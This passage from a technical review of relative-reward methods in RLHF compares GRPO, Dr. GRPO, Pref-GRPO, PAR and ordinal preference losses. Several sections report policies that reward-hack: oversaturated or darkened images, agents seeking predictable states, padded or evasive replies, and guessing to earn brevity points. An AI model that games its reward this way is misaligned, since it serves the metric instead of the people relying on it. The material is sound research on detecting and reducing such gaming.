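Online methods train the policy on responses that keep changing, so any weakness in the reward can gradually shape what the policy writes. Supporters of relative rewards argue that comparing responses makes this training more stable. Instability can mean at least three problems. An update may depend on something arbitrary, such as the scale of a reward model's scores. It may be noisy, so that the policy learns from accidents of sampling or scoring. Or the policy may over-optimise the reward. A relative reward can solve one of these problems but leave another unchanged or even make it worse.

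### Changes to the scores that leave the update alone

The table shows which methods would still make exactly the same update if a developer swapped the reward model for one that scored the same four responses differently. The original scores of A, B, C and D were 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and −0.5.

| Change to the scores | New scores | Methods with the same update |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 11.2, 11.1, 11.0, 9.5 | RLOO, Dr. GRPO, P3O, REBEL, GRPO, GOPO, win rates |
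| Multiply by ten and add a constant | 13, 12, 11, −4 | GRPO, GOPO, win rates |
| Change the gaps but keep the order | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | GOPO, win rates |

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the resulting advantage equals RLOO's up to a constant factor, so the division is what changes the objective. The win rates in the table come from comparing scores, since a pairwise judge has no scores to alter. The table omits PPO because even adding a constant to the rewards can change its update until the value network adjusts, as Wu and colleagues showed when they compared PPO with P3O.

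Ignoring the offset loses no information from the comparisons, because they never determine it. It can also remove a judge's bias. Pairwise judges often favour whichever response comes first, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes fixing the order for each prompt. Position then raises or lowers the rewards of all of a prompt's responses by about the same amount, and subtracting the group average cancels this effect.

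Comparisons do carry information about the scale of the scores. Rescaling each prompt's rewards separately removes the distinction between a prompt with one bad response and a prompt with four equally good ones. Developers who only want to remove the reward model's units could instead divide all rewards by one number shared across prompts, which would preserve that distinction.

### The argument for Pref-GRPO

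Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that GRPO's rescaling causes reward hacking in image generation. When a reward model scores several images made from the same prompt, the scores are often very close. GRPO then divides by a tiny standard deviation and turns trivial gaps into large advantages, which they call *illusory advantages*. As a result, the policy optimises for whatever small bias separates the scores.

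Their argument starts from the distance between each score and the group average, $\Delta r_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)$. Treating an image as a single action and leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient for one prompt is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_r}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Delta r_i\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. They conclude that the size of the gradient is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$.

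Pref-GRPO replaces the score with the group win rate, based on a pairwise judge's verdicts on every pair of images:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\mathbb{1}(y_i \succ y_j).$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the judge prefers image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The best images get rewards near 1 and the worst get rewards near 0, so the rewards are spread much more widely than the scores. The method then normalises the rewards within each group as usual.

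The researchers tested this on FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, using 5,000 training prompts and eight images per prompt. As baselines, they trained the same generator on scores from individual reward models. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but image quality began to collapse at around step 160 and the colours became heavily oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores were more tightly bunched than UnifiedReward's, which fits the explanation.

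The main test was UniGenBench, the researchers' own set of 600 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image contains what its prompt describes. The table also includes results from GenEval and from a model that predicts how attractive people find an image.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 6.20 |
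| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO did best on every measure. However, the aesthetic score is a poor indicator of reward hacking, since it rose even in the HPSv2 run that produced oversaturated images.

### Win rates do not shrink near-ties

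The standard deviation $\sigma_r$ is the typical size of the distances $\Delta r_i$, so they fall together. The claim that the gradient grows as $1/\sigma_r$ doesn't hold, because it would require the distances to stay the same while the standard deviation fell. A group of nearly tied images produces advantages of the same overall size as a group with a clear winner, which is still a problem because the near-tie should get much less weight.

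Win rates have the same problem. Suppose four responses score 1.02, 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges would prefer the best to the worst only 50.7% of the time. The table compares the advantages for this near-tie with those for the running example.

| Method | Scores of 1.02, 1.01, 1.00, 0.99 | Scores of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.015, 0.005, −0.005, −0.015 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, −1.20 |
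| GRPO | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 0.72, 0.57, 0.43, −1.72 |
| Normalised win rates | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

For the near-tie, the win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. They are far more spread out than the scores, but normalisation removes that difference, and the advantages are identical to GRPO's. In the running example, win rates magnify the gaps between A, B and C that GRPO had kept small. Of the three methods, only Dr. GRPO makes a smaller update for the near-tie.

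Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty on prompts where the scores are close. GRPO keeps that penalty separate from the normalised reward, so dividing the reward by 0.011, the standard deviation of the near-tie, has the same effect on the optimum as making $\beta$ about 90 times smaller. If the four responses start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy for the raw scores would give each response a probability between 24.6% and 25.4%. With the normalised advantages as fixed rewards, the probabilities would be 61%, 25%, 10% and 4%.

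Win rates, like GOPO's ranks, limit the influence of outliers, such as an unusually dark image that might score much higher than the rest.

A pairwise judge can also make training less biased, provided it has fewer consistent biases than the reward model. If two images are equally good but the reward model slightly favours dark ones, it scores the darker image higher every time, and converting its scores into win rates preserves that bias. A judge without this bias would choose more or less at random. Each update would still be full-sized and no less noisy, but the random choices would tend to cancel out over many prompts.

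### Most of Pref-GRPO's gain comes with the new judge

Pref-GRPO replaces scores with win rates and also changes the model that judges the images. Wang and colleagues tested the first change alone by training on win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores (fourth row of the results table). This raised the UniGenBench result by 0.70 points. Switching to the pairwise judge, a different model called UnifiedReward-Think, raised it by another 5.14 points. About 88% of the gain over training on scores therefore came with the change of judge, as did 74% of the gain on GenEval.

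The researchers nevertheless describe the relative objective as the main stabilising factor. Their best evidence is sample images, which showed much less of the dark drift when training used win rates from the same scores. This suggests that win rates help by themselves, perhaps by limiting outliers, but the measured improvement is small. Pref-GRPO's largest gains were in rendering written text (12.7 points) and logical reasoning (12.0 points), and a more perceptive judge could reward both more accurately.

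Evaluating two images together may itself make a reward model more accurate. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a study of generated driving scenes, compares a pairwise reward model with one that scores each image separately, both built on the same frozen image encoder. The pairwise model predicted preferences correctly 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the other model, and trained more steadily. This comparison is better controlled than the one in *Pref-GRPO*, but the figures measure the reward models, not the image generators trained on them.

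Wang and colleagues also tested Pref-GRPO with a less reliable judge by reversing each verdict with 10% probability. The UniGenBench result fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the result for scores. Random errors do little damage because they change an expected win rate of $w$ to $0.1 + 0.8w$, and group normalisation removes most of that change. The test doesn't cover errors that always favour the same feature, which are the ones a policy can learn to exploit.

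The extra computing time was moderate. Computing the rewards for one training step took 7 seconds instead of 3 with eight images per prompt, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with 16 images. With 16 images, the number of calls to the judge rose from 64 to 480, but the time rose less steeply because the judge can process many pairs in parallel.

### Tiny rewards can take over training

Experiments with AI agents show more directly how much damage the division can do. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. Agents received 10 points for completing a task and a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. If every attempt in a group fails, the bonus is almost the only difference between them. Write the bonus for attempt $i$ as $\lambda s_i$, where $\lambda$ is its weight. The advantage is then

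$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's weight, so making the bonus smaller doesn't reduce its influence. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the agents finished with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. They had learned to stay in situations where their predictions were always right. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of training without the bonus.

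This bonus was a hand-written reward, but the same problem can occur with a learned preference score. If a developer subtracts a small length penalty as a tie-breaker and a prompt's scores are nearly equal, the penalty accounts for most of the difference in reward, and GRPO weights it as heavily as a real difference in quality. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) cites an earlier finding that length penalties on incorrect answers can make GRPO collapse. It also examines a problem in DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose rewards are all equal. If the software checks for equality after adding bonuses and penalties, the rewards in a group of failures may differ, and the filter may not discard the group.

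### Keeping the scores and dropping the division

*Pref-GRPO* does not report a run that keeps the scores but skips dividing by their standard deviation, which would be the most direct test of its explanation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports this test for text. Its analysis treats each score as the response's true quality plus random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true quality of a prompt's responses has a standard deviation of 1, noise accounts for 1% of the variance in the scores. On a second prompt, where true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.05, noise accounts for 80%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so it gives both prompts updates of the same size. Without that division, the second prompt's advantages would be about nine times smaller than the first's.

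The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a Bradley–Terry-style reward. Dropping the division raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2 from 61.1 to 68.1. The responses also became slightly more varied. In two other pairs of runs, which added different rewards for variety, dropping the division again raised the AlpacaEval result, but in one pair it lowered the creative-writing score by 0.9 points.

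On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, dropping the division by the standard deviation made little difference. This is expected because binary rewards can't be nearly tied. If one response out of eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division enlarges the gap about threefold, which is the most it can do in a group of that size. Learned scores can be nearly tied, so there is no limit to how much the division can enlarge the gaps between them.

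There is also an argument for keeping the division by the standard deviation when rewards are binary. Bay and Yearick show that it gives hard prompts more weight. In large groups, a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time gets 44% of the weight of one it solves half the time, compared with 19% without the division. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO made progress on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled. A small standard deviation on those prompts means that success is rare, but with learned scores it may only mean that the responses are equally good, so the case for extra weight is much weaker.

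### Baselines and limits for PPO

PPO has a different weak point, its value network. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simplify what this network has to learn by subtracting a baseline from the reward before PPO uses it. They generate several responses to each prompt with the starting model, score them, and subtract their average score from the score of each new response to that prompt. This removes any offset $c(x)$, so the value network no longer has to learn it.

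In a test of 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on TL;DR, GPT-4 preferred the summaries from policies trained with contrastive rewards in 39% of comparisons and those from ordinary PPO in 12%, with the rest tied. On HH-RLHF prompts about harmlessness, where human annotators settled the cases that GPT-4 left undecided, contrastive rewards won 32% of comparisons and ordinary PPO won 15%.

Shen and colleagues offer several explanations for the improvement, including that subtracting a baseline penalises prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. But a baseline that is the same for every response to a prompt can't change the policy gradient on average. The improvement more likely comes from less noisy updates and a value network that learns faster.

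Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, also start from the starting model's responses, but they limit how large the reward can get. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big),$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}^{1},\dots,y_{\text{ref}}^{M}$ are responses from the starting model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the average probability that judges prefer the new response to one of the old ones. If D is the only reference response, A gets 0.85, B 0.83 and C 0.82. The reward can't exceed 1, so a policy gains less and less from raising an already high score. Going from five points above the reference to six adds only 0.004.

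They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO for one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model, and the table gives the length-corrected win rates.

| Reward for PPO | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Raw score, standardised with a running mean and deviation | 0.03% |
| Raw score, rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
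| PAR | 70.8% |

The second method's failure shows that fixing the units of the reward isn't enough to stop over-optimisation. The comparison puts the raw score at a disadvantage, because the weight on the KL penalty was only 0.005. In a related run, raising that weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward but improved the win rate.

Taking the difference from a reference response was an important part of PAR. When Fu and colleagues applied the logistic function to the raw score instead, the policy did much worse than when they subtracted the score of even one reference response. An arbitrary offset in the raw scores can push all of a prompt's scores onto the flat part of the curve, where better responses get almost no extra reward. Fu and colleagues report that PAR hardly improves the best checkpoint. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at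 exactly the right time.

PAR made less difference under GRPO, which fits their view that it mainly helps the value network. Another reason is probably that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the four example responses all improve by 3.8 points, to 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 and 3.3, and the reference response scores 0. PAR compresses these scores to 0.993, 0.993, 0.992 and 0.964. Group normalisation then undoes most of the flattening that protects PPO, giving advantages of 0.64, 0.58, 0.52 and −1.73, which are close to those from the raw scores.

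### Over-optimisation under relative rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised policies against the smaller models, the large model's scores for those policies rose and then fell. In 2024, Rafailov and others found similar declines with DPO and IPO, sometimes before the end of the first pass through the data, so training directly on preference pairs doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

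In newer experiments, Fu and colleagues trained four base models on HH-RLHF with several algorithms and used GPT-5-nano to compare the results with the starting models. With Gemma2-9B, PPO on the raw score collapsed suddenly after about 2,600 steps, and its win rate fell to zero. GRPO, with the same learning rate for the policy, declined only mildly late in training. This is good evidence that replacing the value network with a group average can prevent the worst failures.

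But GRPO didn't stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. With Llama-3.1-8B, its reward rose steadily between steps 1,700 and 4,200 while its win rate fell from about 68% to 52%. PAR reduced the damage, ending near 62%, and DPO reached about 74%. The order was different for Qwen3-4B, where GRPO on the raw score reached 84%, PAR 81% and DPO about 77%. The DPO runs used only a tenth of the dataset, roughly 4,300 pairs, so they give little evidence of how its win rate would change with longer training.

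Dropping the standard deviation does not solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues subtracted the group average without dividing, and policies trained on the reward model alone still over-optimised. In the counselling task, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the habits that their penalty-writing model had identified. Wang and colleagues had already objected to simpler fixes, arguing that smaller advantages only slow a policy's progress towards a flawed target. They were right about consistent biases, but smaller advantages are still a sensible response to noise.

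Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits did not prevent hacking either. Penalties worked better. In the counselling runs, the average reply showed fewer than two of the listed habits with penalties, compared with more than four without them. However, "Okay" spread in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered it.

Pairwise judges need similar protection. Beam's first recipe for training on helpfulness peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The final recipe used pairwise verdicts, and the developers still added two graders to catch responses that gamed them. One checked for padding, such as needless follow-up questions, and the other for withheld content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering. The developers set each penalty's strength according to how accurately it matched human labels, and multiplied the preference reward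 by the resulting factors. They also collected new human judgements every two weeks on responses from the latest checkpoints. Their automated judge predicted that Beam would beat the rival model GLM 5.2 in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%.

Combining several rewards can also cause over-optimisation, even when each one is accurate. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied policies that earn one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer. Suppose a careful answer is correct 90% of the time but never short, while a bare guess is always short and never correct. The guess earns 1 point, while the careful answer averages 0.9. In their mathematical model, policies trained with GRPO, Dr. GRPO or an exact policy gradient all end up guessing. Changing how the advantages are normalised doesn't help, because the guess does earn more reward.

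Their remedy is to give the point for brevity only when the answer is correct. With Qwen3-4B, the chance of solving a problem within four attempts was 58% under this rule and 22% when they added the two rewards. Responses were 44% shorter than with a reward for correctness alone. Lowering the weight on brevity had only delayed the collapse. To use the same rule with preference rewards, a developer would need a standard that a response either meets or fails. A Bradley–Terry score doesn't provide one because its zero point is arbitrary, but beating an anchor answer could serve as the standard.

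## Are comparisons more reliable than scores, and does the size of the gap matter?

The case for relative rewards depends on two factual claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that judges compare responses more accurately than they score them individually. The second is that training needs only the order of the responses, so ignoring the gaps between scores does little harm.

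### Ratings and preferences from the same annotators

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) collected both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Annotators rated the helpfulness of each of two responses to a prompt from 0 to 4. They then chose the better one and recorded how much better it was, with no option for a tie. The strength of the preference correlated closely (0.90) with the difference in ratings, but the comparisons captured finer differences. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

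The extra detail in ratings did not produce a clearly better reward model. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter models on each kind of data. On RewardBench, the model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best Bradley–Terry model trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. Training on ratings and then on comparisons gave 93.7, so each kind of data probably contains information the other lacks. However, the annotators saw both responses while rating them, so the ratings may have been partly comparative.

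### Judging responses together or separately

In Jia and colleagues' experiments, policies learned more from an AI judge's joint rankings than from its separate scores. They also measured how steady the two kinds of reward are by running the same judge four times on 500 prompts with eight responses each. A response's reward had an average variance of 0.026 when the judge scored responses separately and 0.016 when it ranked the correct ones together. These variances correspond to typical fluctuations of about 0.16 and 0.13, for rewards that both span one point.

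We can't tell from these figures which reward is better for training. Group normalisation rescales rewards, so training depends on the noise relative to the real differences between responses, and the variances don't account for how widely each reward spreads. Incorrect responses also always get a ranking reward of zero. If the average includes them, as the description suggests, they make ranking look steadier than it is. If half the responses were incorrect, the variance among the correct ones would be 0.032, higher than for separate scoring.

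*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested judges by rewording the prompt. Its benchmark contains 1,097 sets of four responses in different styles, all written by language models. Each response has a prompt for which it is the only suitable answer, and two paraphrases of that prompt. In a set about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. A judge is accurate if it prefers the suitable response, and consistent only if it ranks all four responses in the same order under all three wordings.

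| Judge | Reads responses | Correct on pairs | Correct best of four | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar, 8 billion parameters | Separately | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | Together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | Separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Separately | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

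When Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 read responses together instead of scoring the same responses separately, they were 12 and 15 points more accurate on pairs, but much less consistent. Ties probably explain part of the gain, because a judge gets no credit for giving two responses the same score. A model with 7 billion parameters that scored responses separately was correct on only 43.8% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

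The consistency test is very strict. Each prompt makes one response suitable but doesn't determine the order of the other three, so a judge could pick the right response every time and still fail. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. One that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent. Two models trained with DPO were correct on only about 55% of pairs, yet their consistency was 56% and 59%, similar to that of the best scalar models.

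The two studies' results are compatible. Jia and colleagues repeated the same question and measured how far the reward moved, whereas Zhou and Li changed the question and checked whether the whole ranking stayed the same. Suppose a judge ranks four responses A, B, C, D, then ranks them A, C, B, D when the wording changes. Only the rewards of B and C change, each by a third of the scale, but RMGAP counts this as a complete failure. Judging a group in one call applies the same standard to every response, which can reduce random variation even if the ranking is still sensitive to wording.

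Jia and colleagues also compared two uses of a judge that writes out its verdicts. A scalar reward model doesn't have the random variation that comes from writing out verdicts. In RMGAP, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters was as accurate as a far larger judge that read the responses together, and it was much more consistent. Reading responses together helped general-purpose language models, but it didn't give them an advantage over a model trained specifically to score.

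### Position bias

Human annotators may also favour a response because of its position, as pairwise judges do. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Some of this gap may reflect better responses, because stronger models may have written more of the second ones. Second responses also led by a similar amount in the separate helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues contrast this 5.1-point gap with a 2023 study that found position bias of 25% to 75% in GPT-4 and Claude. Those models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current judges.

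Developers can judge each pair in both orders, as ArenaRL does, and can also train the judge on both orders. When Wang and colleagues did this training with a judge that wrote out its reasons, the judge's RewardBench score rose from 86.8 to 88.1. A model that reads one response at a time isn't affected by the order of the pair.

### Training a separate scorer on comparisons

The best pairwise judge that Wang and colleagues trained scored 90.0 on RewardBench, below their scalar models. They suspect comparing is harder than scoring because the judge must implicitly assess both responses before choosing.

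*IRPM* reports a different result with newer models and data. Its judge critiques and then scores one response at a time, but learns from pairs. For each pair, the judge scores each response four times. A score for the preferred response earns a reward of 1 if it is above the rejected response's average score, and −1 otherwise. The rule for the rejected response is the reverse. GRPO then trains the judge on these rewards.

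The table compares three judges built from the same model with 32 billion parameters and trained on the same 21,000 pairs.

| Judge | Reads | Writes reasoning | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | One response | No | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| IRPM | One response | Yes | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Pairwise judge | Two responses | Yes | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

The averages suggest that a judge can get most of the benefit without reading two responses together. But JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so each result there has a standard error of more than two points. On RM-Bench, which is much larger, the pairwise judge scores clearly higher.

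Averaging several scores for each response narrows the gap further. With eight scores per response, IRPM's average over four benchmarks rose from 77.2 to 81.4, close to the 81.8 of the best pairwise judge in the comparison. One reason is that averaging breaks ties, which fell from 8.2% of pairs to 0.5%.

Training a 7-billion-parameter policy with IRPM's scores also raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, from 47.9% to 54.0%. The gain was smaller with RRM, a pairwise judge that made four times as many judgements per prompt. When IRPM scored each response four times, accuracy reached 56.6%, higher than with another pairwise judge, RM-R1, using the same amount of compute. Comparisons can therefore be good training data for a judge even if it later scores responses one at a time.

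### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues, who argue that order is enough because a reward model only has to identify the best response, call a learned reward $\hat{r}$ *order-consistent* if it ranks every two responses the same way as the true reward $r$:

$$\big(\hat{r}(x_1,y_1) - \hat{r}(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0.$$

Nobody observes the true reward, so Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are more often right when the gap in true reward is larger. They then prove that a model which agrees closely enough with the annotators' labels also gets most of the true order right. In one case, though, a model must match 99.75% of labels to guarantee that it orders 75% of pairs correctly, and the guarantee is weaker if annotators are less than 97.3% accurate on some pairs. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

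Sun and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison, without seeing the other response, and used the log-odds of winning as the reward. In more than 12,000 runs, with a strong reward model in place of human annotators, they used each learned reward to pick the best of 500 responses. The classifiers usually picked better responses than the Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. However, picking the best response depends only on how the rewards rank the responses, so the test can't show whether the size of the gaps between rewards matters for other uses.

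Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove how much a policy can gain from rankings based on noisy comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response has a probability $p$ of being relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy, the expected gain in true reward is at most

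$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

This limit grows very slowly with the amount of data. If the KL budget is large enough not to matter, raising $pM$ from 1,000 to 1 million increases the limit only from $3.9\sigma$ to $5.4\sigma$.

A simple ranking method comes close to this limit. It chooses about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compares every pair once, and ranks the responses by share of wins. For each prompt, the policy then favours the highest-ranked relevant responses as far as the KL budget allows. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain grows at the same rate as the limit, even when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and are therefore often wrong. For a fixed $p$, the gain eventually reaches at least 71% of the limit.

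Noise does little harm in large samples because each response is compared many times. With 1,000 responses, the bound used in the proof puts every response's win rate within 0.12 of its expected value. As the number of responses grows, the expected loss from choosing the top-ranked response instead of the truly best one approaches zero.

The upper limit would still hold if annotators reported the exact reward of every response they saw, because its proof uses only the fact that a policy can't do better than choosing the best response it has data on. So in this model, replacing comparisons with perfect scores could eventually raise the gain by a factor of at most about 1.4.

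Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 separate pairs with the usual logistic loss, so their experiments don't test this ranking method. They measured the highest true reward that best-of-$N$ selection could reach. For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$.

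### When the policy faces a gamble

A policy writes token by token without knowing how a response will turn out, so training one is different from choosing between finished responses. Suppose that, in the running example, an unusual opening to a poem leads to response A (score 1.2) half the time and response D (score −0.5) half the time, while a conventional opening always leads to response C (score 1.0).

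| Reward | Unusual opening | Conventional opening |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | $(1.2 - 0.5)/2 = 0.35$ | 1.0 |
| Points for rank (A 3, B 2, C 1, D 0) | $(3 + 0)/2 = 1.5$ | 1 |

Both rewards put the four responses in the same order, but the conventional opening has the higher average under the original scores and the gamble has the higher average under the ranks. A new reward is guaranteed to keep averages in the same order only if it is the old one multiplied by a positive number, with or without an added constant. The same problem arises when an update improves responses to one prompt and worsens responses to another. Aouad and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the distribution of rewards is known, which lets them estimate a response's reward from the comparisons.

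Bradley–Terry scores may not be the right numbers to average. The gap between two scores reflects how reliably judges prefer one response to the other, which may not match how much the difference matters. For example, almost every judge might notice clumsy formatting, while few notice a dangerous error in a medicine's dosage.

### When scores barely vary

Order also doesn't determine how quickly a policy learns. In another 2025 paper, Razin and others showed that an accurate reward model can teach slowly if its scores barely vary. The policy gradient weights each response by the distance of its reward from the average, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

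$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar{r})\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]\big\| \le \sigma_r \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\|\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\|^2},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over the policy's own responses.

If a reward model divided all four example scores by 100, it would still order every pair correctly and choose A as the best, but the policy gradient would be 100 times smaller. With $\beta = 1$ and responses that start out equally likely, the KL-penalised optimum would give A, B and C 25.1% each and D 24.7%, instead of 34%, 31%, 28% and 6%. A reward model can also do well on a benchmark of responses from many models but barely distinguish between responses from a single policy.

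GRPO and GOPO would avoid this slowdown because they do not depend on the scale of the scores, but they still magnify noise when scores are nearly tied.

### Asking annotators how much better

Developers who want more reliable gaps can ask annotators how large they are. Wang and colleagues tested two ways to use the strength of a preference, $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". With $\Delta$ for the score of the preferred response minus that of the other, the losses are

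$$\text{margin:}\;\; -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \text{scaled:}\;\; -m \log \sigma(\Delta).$$

If annotators call A much better than D and the current reward gap is 1.7, the ordinary loss is 0.17, the margin loss is 1.54 and the scaled loss is 0.50. The margin loss strongly pushes the reward gap well above 3, while the scaled loss counts the pair three times.

On RewardBench, the reward models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. When Wang and colleagues trained policies directly with DPO, preference strength made no clear difference. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% for the ordinary, margin and scaled versions, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. The earlier tests of REBEL, which trains on score gaps, were also mixed.

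Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that these losses use hand-picked numbers and don't model how people choose a grade. They instead adapt ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Their model learns a threshold $\zeta_k$ for each grade $k$, and the probability that an annotator prefers the first response by at least grade $k$ is $\sigma(\Delta - \zeta_k)$, where $\Delta$ is now the first response's score minus the second's.

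Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative thresholds for the opposite preference. For the gap of 1.7 between A and D, annotators should call A much better 21% of the time, better 34% and slightly better 22%. They should call the two about equal 13% of the time and prefer D in the remaining 10%.

Graded labels can stop a gap from growing. A single ordinary label preferring A pushes the gap up without limit, but a "slightly better" label fits best at a gap of 1.0, midway between its two thresholds, and pulls a larger gap back down. Only the top grade still pushes the gap up without limit. If the model predicts every grade correctly, training can also lower the loss by scaling up the scores and thresholds together, so Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on large thresholds.

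The symmetric version of this method beat the margin loss, the scaled loss and a third hand-tuned loss, all three, in seven of twelve comparisons across three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. In a separate test against ordinary Bradley–Terry training, it reduced errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282.

The average score gap on those errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50, which Afsharrad and colleagues treat as a major gain for reinforcement learning. But each model has its own scale, and dividing all of a model's scores by ten would shrink this figure tenfold without correcting any errors.

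A better test of the gaps is whether they predict how strongly people prefer one response to another. On 448 unseen pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. With thresholds fitted after training, the best of the other models got 16.1% exactly right. That baseline is very weak, because about 22% of pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference showed no overall preference, so always guessing "about equal" would probably have done better.

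The exact grades seem to matter little for ranking responses. Shifting labels by one grade, even for every training pair, left the ordinal model's RewardBench average between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels.

Rewarding larger gaps can harm training. One version of IRPM rewarded its judge according to how far the preferred response's scores exceeded the rejected one's, instead of using a fixed reward for the right order. The judge's scores kept moving further apart after the order was right, and training collapsed. GRPO probably made this worse by magnifying small differences in reward.

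In IRPM, preference strength was more useful for choosing data and setting a limited target. Leaving out pairs with weak preferences raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 70.7% to 72.9%. Accuracy rose to 74.0% when the preferred response had to lead by one point if annotators had called it "much better", and by any amount if they had called it "better".

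## What is lost when each response gets one number?

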